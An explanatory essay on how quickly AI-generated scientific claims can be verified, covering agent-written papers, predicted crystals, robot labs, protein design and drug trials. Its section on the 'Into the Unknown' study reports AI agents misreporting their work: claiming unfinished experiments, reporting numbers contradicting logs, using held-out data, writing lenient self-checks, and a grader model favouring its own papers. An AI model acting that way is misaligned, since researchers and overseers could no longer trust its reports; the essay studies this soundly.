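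Comparing a new method with an older one, called a baseline, also requires expert judgment. The new method can score higher because its author spent a week adjusting its settings and ran the baseline with the default ones. The code may show this, but a reader has to know which settings a competent user of the older method would choose.

Random seeds and execution traces make these problems easier to find. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and a trace logs what the system did, including the runs that the paper leaves out. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 20 (83%) had released code but only 9 (38%) had released seeds or traces. The sample is small, and five of the systems come from neighboring fields such as chemistry. But two people classifying the same systems agreed more often on what a project had released than on questions of interpretation, such as how autonomous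 a system was. For most of these projects, readers can run the code but can't find out how many attempts came before the published one.

### Into the Unknown

In October 2026, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a large test of AI-written research in which the complete records were available. The team worked with ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each of 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, the scientists proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published and that needed only a computer. They also set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. An AI model turned these conditions into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected.

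Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet and had no time limit. The researchers also told the agents every condition in advance. Each agent had to hand in its code and logs along with the paper, and GPT-6 Astra graded the whole package four times. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part of the checklist that concerns integrity:

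| Integrity defect | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains ready-made results presented as computed | 2 |

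One failed item was enough to fail a paper, and many of the failures were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalyzed all the grading records, cite one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. But strict grading explains only a little of the result, because 104 of the 135 papers would still fail if each were allowed to fail a tenth of the items.

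A careful referee with only the manuscript could not have found most of these defects, such as the number 400 where it should have been 320. Even the agents' own checks could be misleading. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script covered them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the script instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking of this kind in 58.

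Having the files isn't enough either, unless the reader knows where each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 did appear somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to something else. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the new method was the baseline's accuracy. An automatic check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted those 47. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct, but it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of those it didn't certify were also correct.

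The count of 114 depends on the grader. GPT-6 Astra, which graded the papers, was also one of the nine agents, and it gave its own papers the best marks. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity and none from six of the other agents. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6. But Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest defects in papers by OpenAI's models, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

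It is also unclear how well human authors would have done, because nobody had carried out these follow-up studies before. Human papers contain similar errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But the defects in *Into the Unknown* were found only because the agents had to submit their files, which journals often don't require.

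### Which parts of computational science are easy to check?

Claims in computational science are easy to check when they are about a program or its output. A computer can confirm that one program runs faster than another on given hardware, that a proposed solution satisfies an equation, or that released code reproduces a table. It can also check a Rocq or Lean proof that a program never crashes within stated limits. A prediction is easy to check if someone else holds the test data and allows only a few submissions, since this prevents leakage and most selective reporting.

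Good records can make even a whole paper fairly quick to audit. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours per paper, and the automatic grading took about 28 minutes. The grading time excludes the time scientists spent writing and correcting the conditions. Grading also required a complete set of files, but 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the final runs. Without such a plan, a reader can't tell whether the agent chose its measure of success after seeing the results.

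The reputation is much less deserved for general claims, such as that one method is better than another or that a particular mechanism explains why a method works. About half of the 15 follow-up studies were exploratory. In one, the question was where a theory of plasmas stops agreeing with detailed simulations, and no single score could settle whether an agent had answered it well. The reputation is also much less deserved for simulations of nature, which can be free of bugs and perfectly reproducible but still rest on wrong physical assumptions.

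## How quickly can a laboratory check predicted molecules and materials?

A chemist can test a simulation's assumptions by making the substance and measuring it, which can take anywhere from minutes to years. In the best-known test of AI-predicted materials, a robot mixed and heated powders without much trouble, but researchers disagreed about what it had made.

### One compound, from database to sample

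Public databases list hundreds of thousands of crystals calculated to be stable, and nobody has made most of them. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to make 34 of them, including TiPt₅Si, a compound of titanium, platinum and silicon.

Learned models are the fastest check, usually taking under a second. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) treats them as filters for choosing which candidates to simulate properly. One such model uses only the chemical formula to estimate the probability that two or more elements will mix randomly on the same positions in the crystal. For TiPt₅Si, the estimate was 18%. A low probability is favorable because the databases assume that each element occupies its own positions.

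The simulation uses density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for approximating a crystal's energy, and typically takes hours of computing. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose elements A and B have energy 0 and the compound AB has −100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A new compound A₃B has the same composition as a mixture with half its atoms in AB and half in pure A, which averages −50 meV per atom. If A₃B is at −60 meV, it is stable. But if somebody then finds A₂B at −90 meV, a mixture of A₂B and A averages −67.5 meV, and A₃B is no longer stable. Calling a compound stable is therefore a claim about every possible competing mixture, including those containing compounds that nobody has thought of.

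TiPt₅Si is lower in energy than its known competitors by 16.5 meV per atom in one database and 25.6 meV per atom in another. These margins are small, and 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

The researchers made the compound, TiPt₅Si, by melting the elements together with an electric arc, three to five times for 15–30 seconds each, and then keeping the sample at 1000 °C for a week. TiPt₅Si is 93% platinum by weight, so a one-gram sample contains tens of dollars' worth of metal. They identified the product by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off a ground-up crystal most strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, and researchers adjust a model crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. Recording a pattern usually takes minutes to hours. The predicted structure made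 up 91% of the sample.

TiPt₅Ge, which has germanium in place of the silicon in TiPt₅Si, didn't form, although both databases listed it as the more stable of the two. The sample separated into platinum and a compound of platinum and germanium.

A successful synthesis doesn't show that a compound is useful. Measuring its electrical resistance can take an afternoon, but putting a battery material through 1,000 two-hour charging cycles takes 83 days. Other laboratories then have to repeat the result. In July 2023, a Korean group announced that a cheap compound called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, and within about a month other groups had made it and traced the reported drop in resistance to an impurity. Repetition is slower when the recipe needs rare equipment. According to the forum post *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon*, sharing data between laboratories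 is almost meaningless for some problems, because vacuum chambers get dirty and calibrations drift.

### GNoME and the problem of disorder

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced predictions on a far larger scale. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a set of learned models that estimate a crystal's energy. The researchers used the models to filter candidates, checked the remaining ones with DFT, and added the results to the training data for the next round. DFT calculations confirmed fewer than 6% of the selected structures at first and more than 80% by the end. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with the materials in earlier databases, and 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other.

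Merchant and colleagues checked GNoME's predictions with DFT, so the hit rate measures agreement with DFT. A more accurate version of DFT confirmed 84% of the compounds with two or three elements, and 736 of the stable structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches show that GNoME can be right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody recorded how many other predicted crystals chemists had tried and failed to make.

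*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. About 11% of GNoME's entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, some of which are available only in minute amounts. A more general problem is that GNoME often gives nearly identical elements separate positions in the crystal. In DyHo₂Rh₉, for example, dysprosium and holmium are so alike chemically that they would almost certainly mix across those positions.

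DFT does not account for this because it calculates energies at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, random mixing lowers the free energy, which determines which structure forms. For two elements in equal amounts, the reduction is kT ln 2 per atom on the shared positions, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1000 °C this is about 76 meV, so if an ordered arrangement is only 20 meV lower in energy, a disordered crystal forms instead. Chemists may have known about that disordered crystal for decades.

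Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten GNoME entries at random and found a known counterpart for every one, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but the symmetry statistics cover the whole database. Its four most common symmetry types account for about 34% of the entries, and all four lack a center of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a center of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1%. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) also traces GNoME's surplus of low-symmetry crystals to artificial ordering.

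A newer comparison, *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026), found structural matches in 55 sources for only 3.3% of the GNoME structures it tested. The matching method leaves out disordered crystals, so the low match rate can't refute this criticism of GNoME.

### What did the A-Lab make?

On the same day as the GNoME paper, a group at Berkeley reported that its robot laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and X-ray it. Software then identifies what formed, and if less than half of the sample is the target, an algorithm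 suggests another recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes:

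| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The model crystal fitted the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

They reasoned that the predicted Mg₃NiO₄ crystal, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, would produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern has none. The product could instead be an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. In a mixture that is three-quarters magnesium, the width should be about 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203 ångströms, the same as in the A-Lab's own file for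 the product.

The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded with a formal *Author Correction*. They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They also count a partly disordered version of the target as a success.

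The two sides now disagree less than their numbers make it seem. The correction withdraws the claim to have discovered dozens of materials, and the critics never denied that robots can do the mixing and heating. But the two sides still apply different standards. Szymanski and colleagues report that each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues want evidence that no known material explains the pattern equally well, which is the right standard for a claim of discovery.

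### Why identification was the weak link

A powder pattern is a list of peak positions and heights, and different crystals can give almost the same list. If two elements alternate in a crystal rather than mix, the pattern often shows this only as a few faint extra peaks. The height of these peaks depends on how differently the elements scatter X-rays, which depends mainly on their number of electrons. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so a crystal in which they alternate gives nearly the same pattern as one in which they mix. One of the A-Lab's products contained both elements. Leeman and colleagues identify it and four other products as probable relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

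The same difficulty affects careful human work. In two of the Florida compounds, the only question was whether iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron, were ordered. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, ordering would have added peaks at most 0.04% as high as the strongest one, so X-rays couldn't answer the question. Neutrons distinguish iron from cobalt easily, but neutron beams are available only at reactors and large accelerators, where researchers often wait months for time.

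Searching for similar known materials is much quicker. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that within seconds found close matches in the main database of known crystals for all 43 A-Lab products, including partial successes. A close match doesn't prove that two materials are the same, but a chemist can use it to identify which alternatives to rule out.

The developers of MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, made one showcase compound in the laboratory. The product was a disordered compound that chemists had first made in 1971. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that it was in MatterGen's training data.

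Di Gianluca and colleagues used a much stricter count in their own test, in which only 8 of the 34 targets formed with the predicted structure or another ordered one. Only three of these, including TiPt₅Si, were ordered compounds that nobody had reported before at that composition. None of the 14 targets with a predicted disorder above 50% succeeded. Attempting only the 11 targets with low predicted disorder, a stable energy and a structure that didn't collapse in simulation would have produced the same eight successes, but the researchers chose these filters after seeing the results, so the filters need testing on new compounds. Success also depends heavily on the chemistry. Earlier groups made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, but none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

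### Proteins are easier to identify

Biologists usually know which protein they have made, because they order DNA that encodes the sequence they want and cells build the protein from it. A mass spectrometer can confirm the protein's weight, but determining how the chain folds is harder.

The CASP contest has tested predictions of protein structure since 1994. Its organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give entrants only the sequences. Entrants can't tune a method to answers they haven't seen, which rules out most of the leakage described for machine-learning experiments. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of many experiments. Scoring an entry takes almost no time, but only because a laboratory has already spent months or years determining the structure.

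AlphaFold also rates its confidence in each part of a structure from 0 to 100. The ratings are generally useful, and floppy regions usually get low ones. The ratings are less reliable for proteins unlike those in the training data. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold often predicts only one of them and gives it a high rating. A single mutation can stop a protein from folding while barely changing the prediction or its rating.

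Laboratories can test quickly whether a designed protein binds its target. They fix one of the two to a sensor, wash the other over it, and measure how much sticks. The tighter the binding, the lower the concentration of protein needed to occupy half the targets. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, half of the targets had at least one design that bound, and the whole process took less than two weeks. The open-source program BindCraft, also published in 2025, had success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

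With hit rates like these, a small laboratory can test one plate of candidates where it once needed thousands. But a protein can bind well and still do nothing useful. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that checking a predicted function means building the protein and testing it in a living system.

### What self-driving laboratories can check

A self-driving laboratory is a robotic setup in which software chooses each experiment from earlier results. It works best when its instrument directly measures what the researchers want to improve. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, which made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and tuned them for brightness and color purity at six target energies. If the instrument measures a brighter glow, the recipe has improved, even if nobody knows the position of each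 atom. The A-Lab's claims were harder to check because they were about which material it had made, and its instrument could give only indirect evidence of that.

Throughput depends on the experiment. The A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day, while a line for thin-film devices such as solar cells has an estimated capacity of 216 devices per working day, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. Neither rate includes testing how long the products last.

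Each setup also has a narrow range. The A-Lab works in open air, so its targets must not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. It heated samples for only four hours and couldn't regrind and reheat them. Slow reactions explain 11 of its 17 failures. When people reground samples by hand and raised the temperature, two more targets formed. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) lists high temperatures, complex processing and multi-step fabrication as continuing obstacles. Aspuru-Guzik writes in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) that existing laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting them takes extensive engineering. The system in that paper designs and configures its own setup, and has had one real test, making quantum dots.

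These laboratories are still expensive. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 of them at the University of Toronto and describes the program as still in its build phase. A seven-year federal grant of about C$200 million supports them, though it also pays for much else. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. He also says that automation covers "mostly some chemistry experiments" and becomes much harder with animals. Robots can handle samples quickly, but they can't speed up a mouse's aging, and mice vary far more than vials of the same solution.

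### Which chemical questions are cheap to check?

The times below are rough, and assume that the laboratory already has the sample and the equipment.

| Question | Usual check | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| How much product did the reaction give? | Separate the mixture and measure each part | Minutes to hours |
| Does the molecule bind its target? | Binding assay | Days, or weeks including production |
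| What is the crystal's structure? | X-ray diffraction | Hours, or months if it needs neutrons |
| Will it last ten years? | Accelerated aging, then normal use | Months for an estimate, ten years for the answer |
| Can a factory make it? | Pilot plant | Months to years |
| Is it toxic? | Cells, then animals, then people | Days for cells, about two years for cancer in rodents |

Accelerated aging with heat is a proxy for aging under normal conditions. Many reactions run about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so a material at 85 °C may age 2⁶ = 64 times as fast as at 25 °C, and a test of about 57 days may stand in for ten years. This works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. A plastic that softens at 70 °C will fail the test for a reason that doesn't occur at room temperature, and moisture or sunlight may destroy a material that tolerates heat well.

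Making more of a substance can change the result too. A vessel ten times as wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface area to lose heat through, so a reaction that is safe in a flask can overheat in a tank. Rainbow's developers scaled up their nanocrystal synthesis 30-fold, which is encouraging but still far below factory scale.

Toxicity is the hardest of these questions because "safe" is a claim about every organ, dose and length of exposure. A chemist can show in an afternoon that a molecule kills liver cells. If the cells survive, the molecule may still damage the heart or cause cancer after a year. Even if animal tests find no harm, it must still be tested in patients.

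## Why does checking a medical claim take years?

Finding out whether a new drug helps patients usually takes more than ten years, even if designing the molecule took months. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The first tests, such as checking in a laboratory whether a protein binds to its target, take weeks. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, outside laboratories found that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Later tests take longer because researchers have to wait for people to recover, get worse or die.

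### From cells to patients

Researchers usually test a drug first in a cell assay, where they add it to human cells and measure, for example, how much scar tissue the cells produce. Next they give the drug to animals to see whether it works against a similar disease in a whole body and at what dose it becomes harmful. Human trials follow in three phases.

| Stage | Main question | Typical time | Cost of one study | Share that advance |
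|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell assay | Does it do anything to the cells? | Days to weeks | Thousands of dollars | No reliable figure |
| Animal studies | Is it safe enough to try in people? | 1–2 years | A few million dollars for the full set | 69% |
| Phase I (20–100 people) | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | $1–7 million | 52% |
| Phase II (up to a few hundred) | Is there any sign that it works? | 3.6 years | $7–20 million | 29% |
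| Phase III (hundreds to thousands) | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 3.3 years | $12–53 million | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 1.3 years | Over $4 million in fees | 91% |

The times and success rates in the last four rows come from an analysis of 2011–2020 by BIO, a US industry group. The times include the wait before the next stage. The trial costs are older estimates made for the US government, so current costs are higher. About 8% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market (the product of the last four success rates), and those that do take 10.5 years on average.

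Phase II has the lowest success rate of the trial phases, and it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. Success in animals is weak evidence that it will. Ineichen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 367 treatments tested in animals and found that half reached a human study, but only 5% reached approval.

### Why a trial needs thousands of people

Imagine a drug to prevent heart attacks. Over five years, 10% of patients on a placebo have one, and the drug lowers this to 8%. Researchers assign patients to the two groups at random, so that apart from the drug the groups differ only by chance. They usually want a 5% significance level, which means at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect if the drug does nothing. They also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, each group needs

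n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 people.

With 3,200 people per group, the researchers expect 320 heart attacks on placebo (10%) and 256 on the drug (8%), a difference of 64. Chance alone makes this difference vary with a standard deviation of about 23, so 64 is about 2.8 standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard deviations, and expecting a difference 0.84 above that threshold gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching it. Smaller effects require much larger trials. If the drug lowered the rate only to 9%, each group would need about 13,500 people.

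No computation can shorten the five years, because the data don't exist until the heart attacks happen. Researchers can shorten the trial somewhat by enrolling more people. After one year, the rates might be 2% and 1.6%, and a trial that stopped then would need about 17,300 people per group, or 28,000 more in total than the five-year trial. At about $41,000 per patient, the median for trials that supported US approvals in 2015–17, the additional patients would cost more than $1 billion. The shorter trial would also miss any benefit that takes more than a year to appear.

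### Which delays come from institutions?

In 2020 a British trial called RECOVERY compared the steroid dexamethasone with usual care in 6,425 hospital patients with COVID-19, almost exactly as many patients as in the heart-attack trial. The result came about three months after the first patient enrolled. The drug cut deaths within 28 days from 25.7% of patients to 22.9%.

RECOVERY was fast partly because of its institutions. It enrolled its first patient nine days after its organizers drafted the protocol, hospitals across the country took part, and doctors had little paperwork. Ordinarily, a trial can wait months for funding, ethics approval and contracts with each hospital, and recruiting often takes a year or more. But RECOVERY's outcome was also known within 28 days, and its hospitals were full of eligible patients. Even with the same institutions, the trial of the heart-attack drug would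 still have needed five years of follow-up.

Whether the delay is mostly biological or institutional depends on the disease. An antibiotic for a bladder infection works or fails within days, so institutions cause nearly all the delay in testing it. In a disease that progresses over decades, like Alzheimer's, much of the delay is biological. Slow recruitment can have either cause, since a rare disease has few patients however well the hospitals are organized.

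### What Google's Co-Scientist got right

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of the same name, whose agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. The company reports that the system spends most of its computation "verifying" hypotheses. It does this by checking them against papers and databases, which can't establish whether an untested drug works.

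Co-Scientist's best-known drug result concerns liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs to test, and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. This is a real experimental result, but it belongs in the first row of the table. One of the two drugs, vorinostat, is already sold for a rare lymphoma, so doctors know a lot about its side effects, but side effects that are acceptable in cancer treatment may not be acceptable in someone who takes the drug for years to protect the liver. A trial would still have to show that patients' scarring improves and that fewer of them develop liver failure.

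The comparison with Peltz is also weaker than it sounds. If all five drugs were equally likely to work and two did, Co-Scientist's three picks would include both 30% of the time by chance.

In the other famous case, the experiments came before the AI's hypothesis. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had found that the DNA acquires tails from viruses that let it enter new hosts. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five hypotheses within two days, with this one at the top. He could check it immediately only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible but untested hypotheses and a good suggestion about which to test first.

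Co-Scientist also had a substantial clue. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group showed that this DNA takes tails from viruses. The unpublished finding was that the tails come from viruses of different species. Making that connection was still useful, but one match doesn't show how often Co-Scientist's top hypothesis is right.

### The repeats that 950 agents found

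On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

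In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use the name ART for the system, which consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anyone with the sequences can confirm the repeats in minutes. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus turns the repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. So the repeats probably do something, but nobody knows what. Constantin notes that the team hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

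Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR gene editing, whose history is a useful guide to the work that remains. Researchers described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they help bacteria fight viruses, and turned the system into a programmable DNA-cutting tool in 2012. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in 2023. Most unusual repeats never lead to a medicine. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

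There is also a dispute about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He kept drafts of it on a private Claude account. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic used his work, and the company denies that its team learned from his conversations. If the findings match and Anthropic's team did not learn from his conversations, the two groups found the pattern independently. That would be good evidence that the pattern is real, but it would not show what the pattern does.

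### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone much further. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months. The drug reduced fibrosis in animals and was safe enough in a Phase I trial of 78 healthy volunteers for testing to continue.

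In the next trial, Phase IIa, 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), it rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

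The result is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients. Based on the published confidence intervals, the margin of error on the 119 mL difference is roughly 130 mL, so the data are compatible with no effect. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, which makes that result more likely to be partly luck.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* (2025) reported that Insilico planned to skip Phase IIb, a larger trial that would have retested the effect and the dose, and go straight to Phase III in China. The company announced the start of Phase III on 7 July 2026. The trial should enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, so results are unlikely before 2028. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says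 rentosertib will be the first drug of its kind if it outperforms the standard of care and modifies the disease. Nobody has shown either yet, and because the trial uses a placebo, it won't directly compare rentosertib with another drug.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along, though it is debatable whether AI designed it. Nimbus and Schrödinger used physics simulations and machine learning to develop it for a target researchers already knew. Takeda, which now owns it, announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten placebo in two Phase III trials. Psoriasis is convenient to study because doctors can see after 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

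An early sign of benefit can also disappear. The company Recursion used AI to find a new use for an existing compound, REC-994, in a disease of the brain's blood vessels. After a year of treatment, scans of patients on the higher dose looked promising. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the improvement, and Recursion dropped the program in May 2025.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted how AI-discovered drugs had done in trials up to the end of 2023. They found that 21 of 24 Phase I trials succeeded, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 Phase II trials did. Ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is well made, and AI can learn how to design such molecules from data on thousands of earlier ones. Phase II tests whether the theory of the disease is right.

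### Surrogate endpoints

Lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint, a proxy that researchers measure because it changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Using a surrogate can save years, but patients can die if it doesn't reliably predict that outcome.

Trials of HIV drugs can measure viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see who develops AIDS. Viral load responds to treatment within weeks, while AIDS can take years. In a 1997 trial with 1,156 patients, adding the drug indinavir to two older ones lowered viral load and also cut the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. Other trials found the same link, and regulators came to accept viral load as the basis for approving new HIV drugs. Viral load works well as a substitute because a drug that lowers it acts on the cause of the disease.

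Two heart-rhythm drugs reduced the symptom doctors were treating but increased deaths. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already done this and randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The extra beats were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and counting them didn't reveal that the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms.

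The trial shows why researchers need evidence that changing a surrogate with a drug changes the outcome, as well as evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome in untreated patients. A new type of drug may also have harms that earlier types didn't.

Lung capacity is somewhere in between. It measures the damage directly, and patients who lose it faster die sooner. But the two trials that led to the approval of nintedanib, an existing drug for pulmonary fibrosis, showed a clear benefit for lung capacity and no clear benefit for survival. Among 1,061 patients, 5.5% of those on the drug and 7.8% of those on placebo died within a year, a difference that could be due to chance. Rentosertib's Phase III trial has less than a third as many patients, so even if it goes well, it probably won't settle whether the drug helps patients live longer.

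### How much time could new methods save?

AI already shortens the work before trials. Insilico says it needs 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for formal safety studies, while the industry usually needs two and a half to four years. That saves one to three years, but trials and review still take 10.5 years. Proposals for shortening trials and review differ a lot in how much time they could save.

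Better surrogates could save the most time. Replacing five years of counting heart attacks with a 12-week blood test would save more than four years. The typical saving is smaller, because recruiting patients takes time whatever the researchers measure. For cancer drugs, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated that using surrogates instead of survival shortens a study by about 11 months. Researchers must also validate each surrogate in long trials first, so it would take years to establish that a surrogate AI proposed in an afternoon is trustworthy.

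Adaptive trials let researchers change a trial's design as results arrive, under rules fixed in advance. They can drop a failing dose, stop early if the answer is clear, or go from Phase II to Phase III without a break. The RECOVERY trial tested several treatments at once in this way. Removing the gap between phases might save six months to a year, but patients' outcomes still take just as long to appear.

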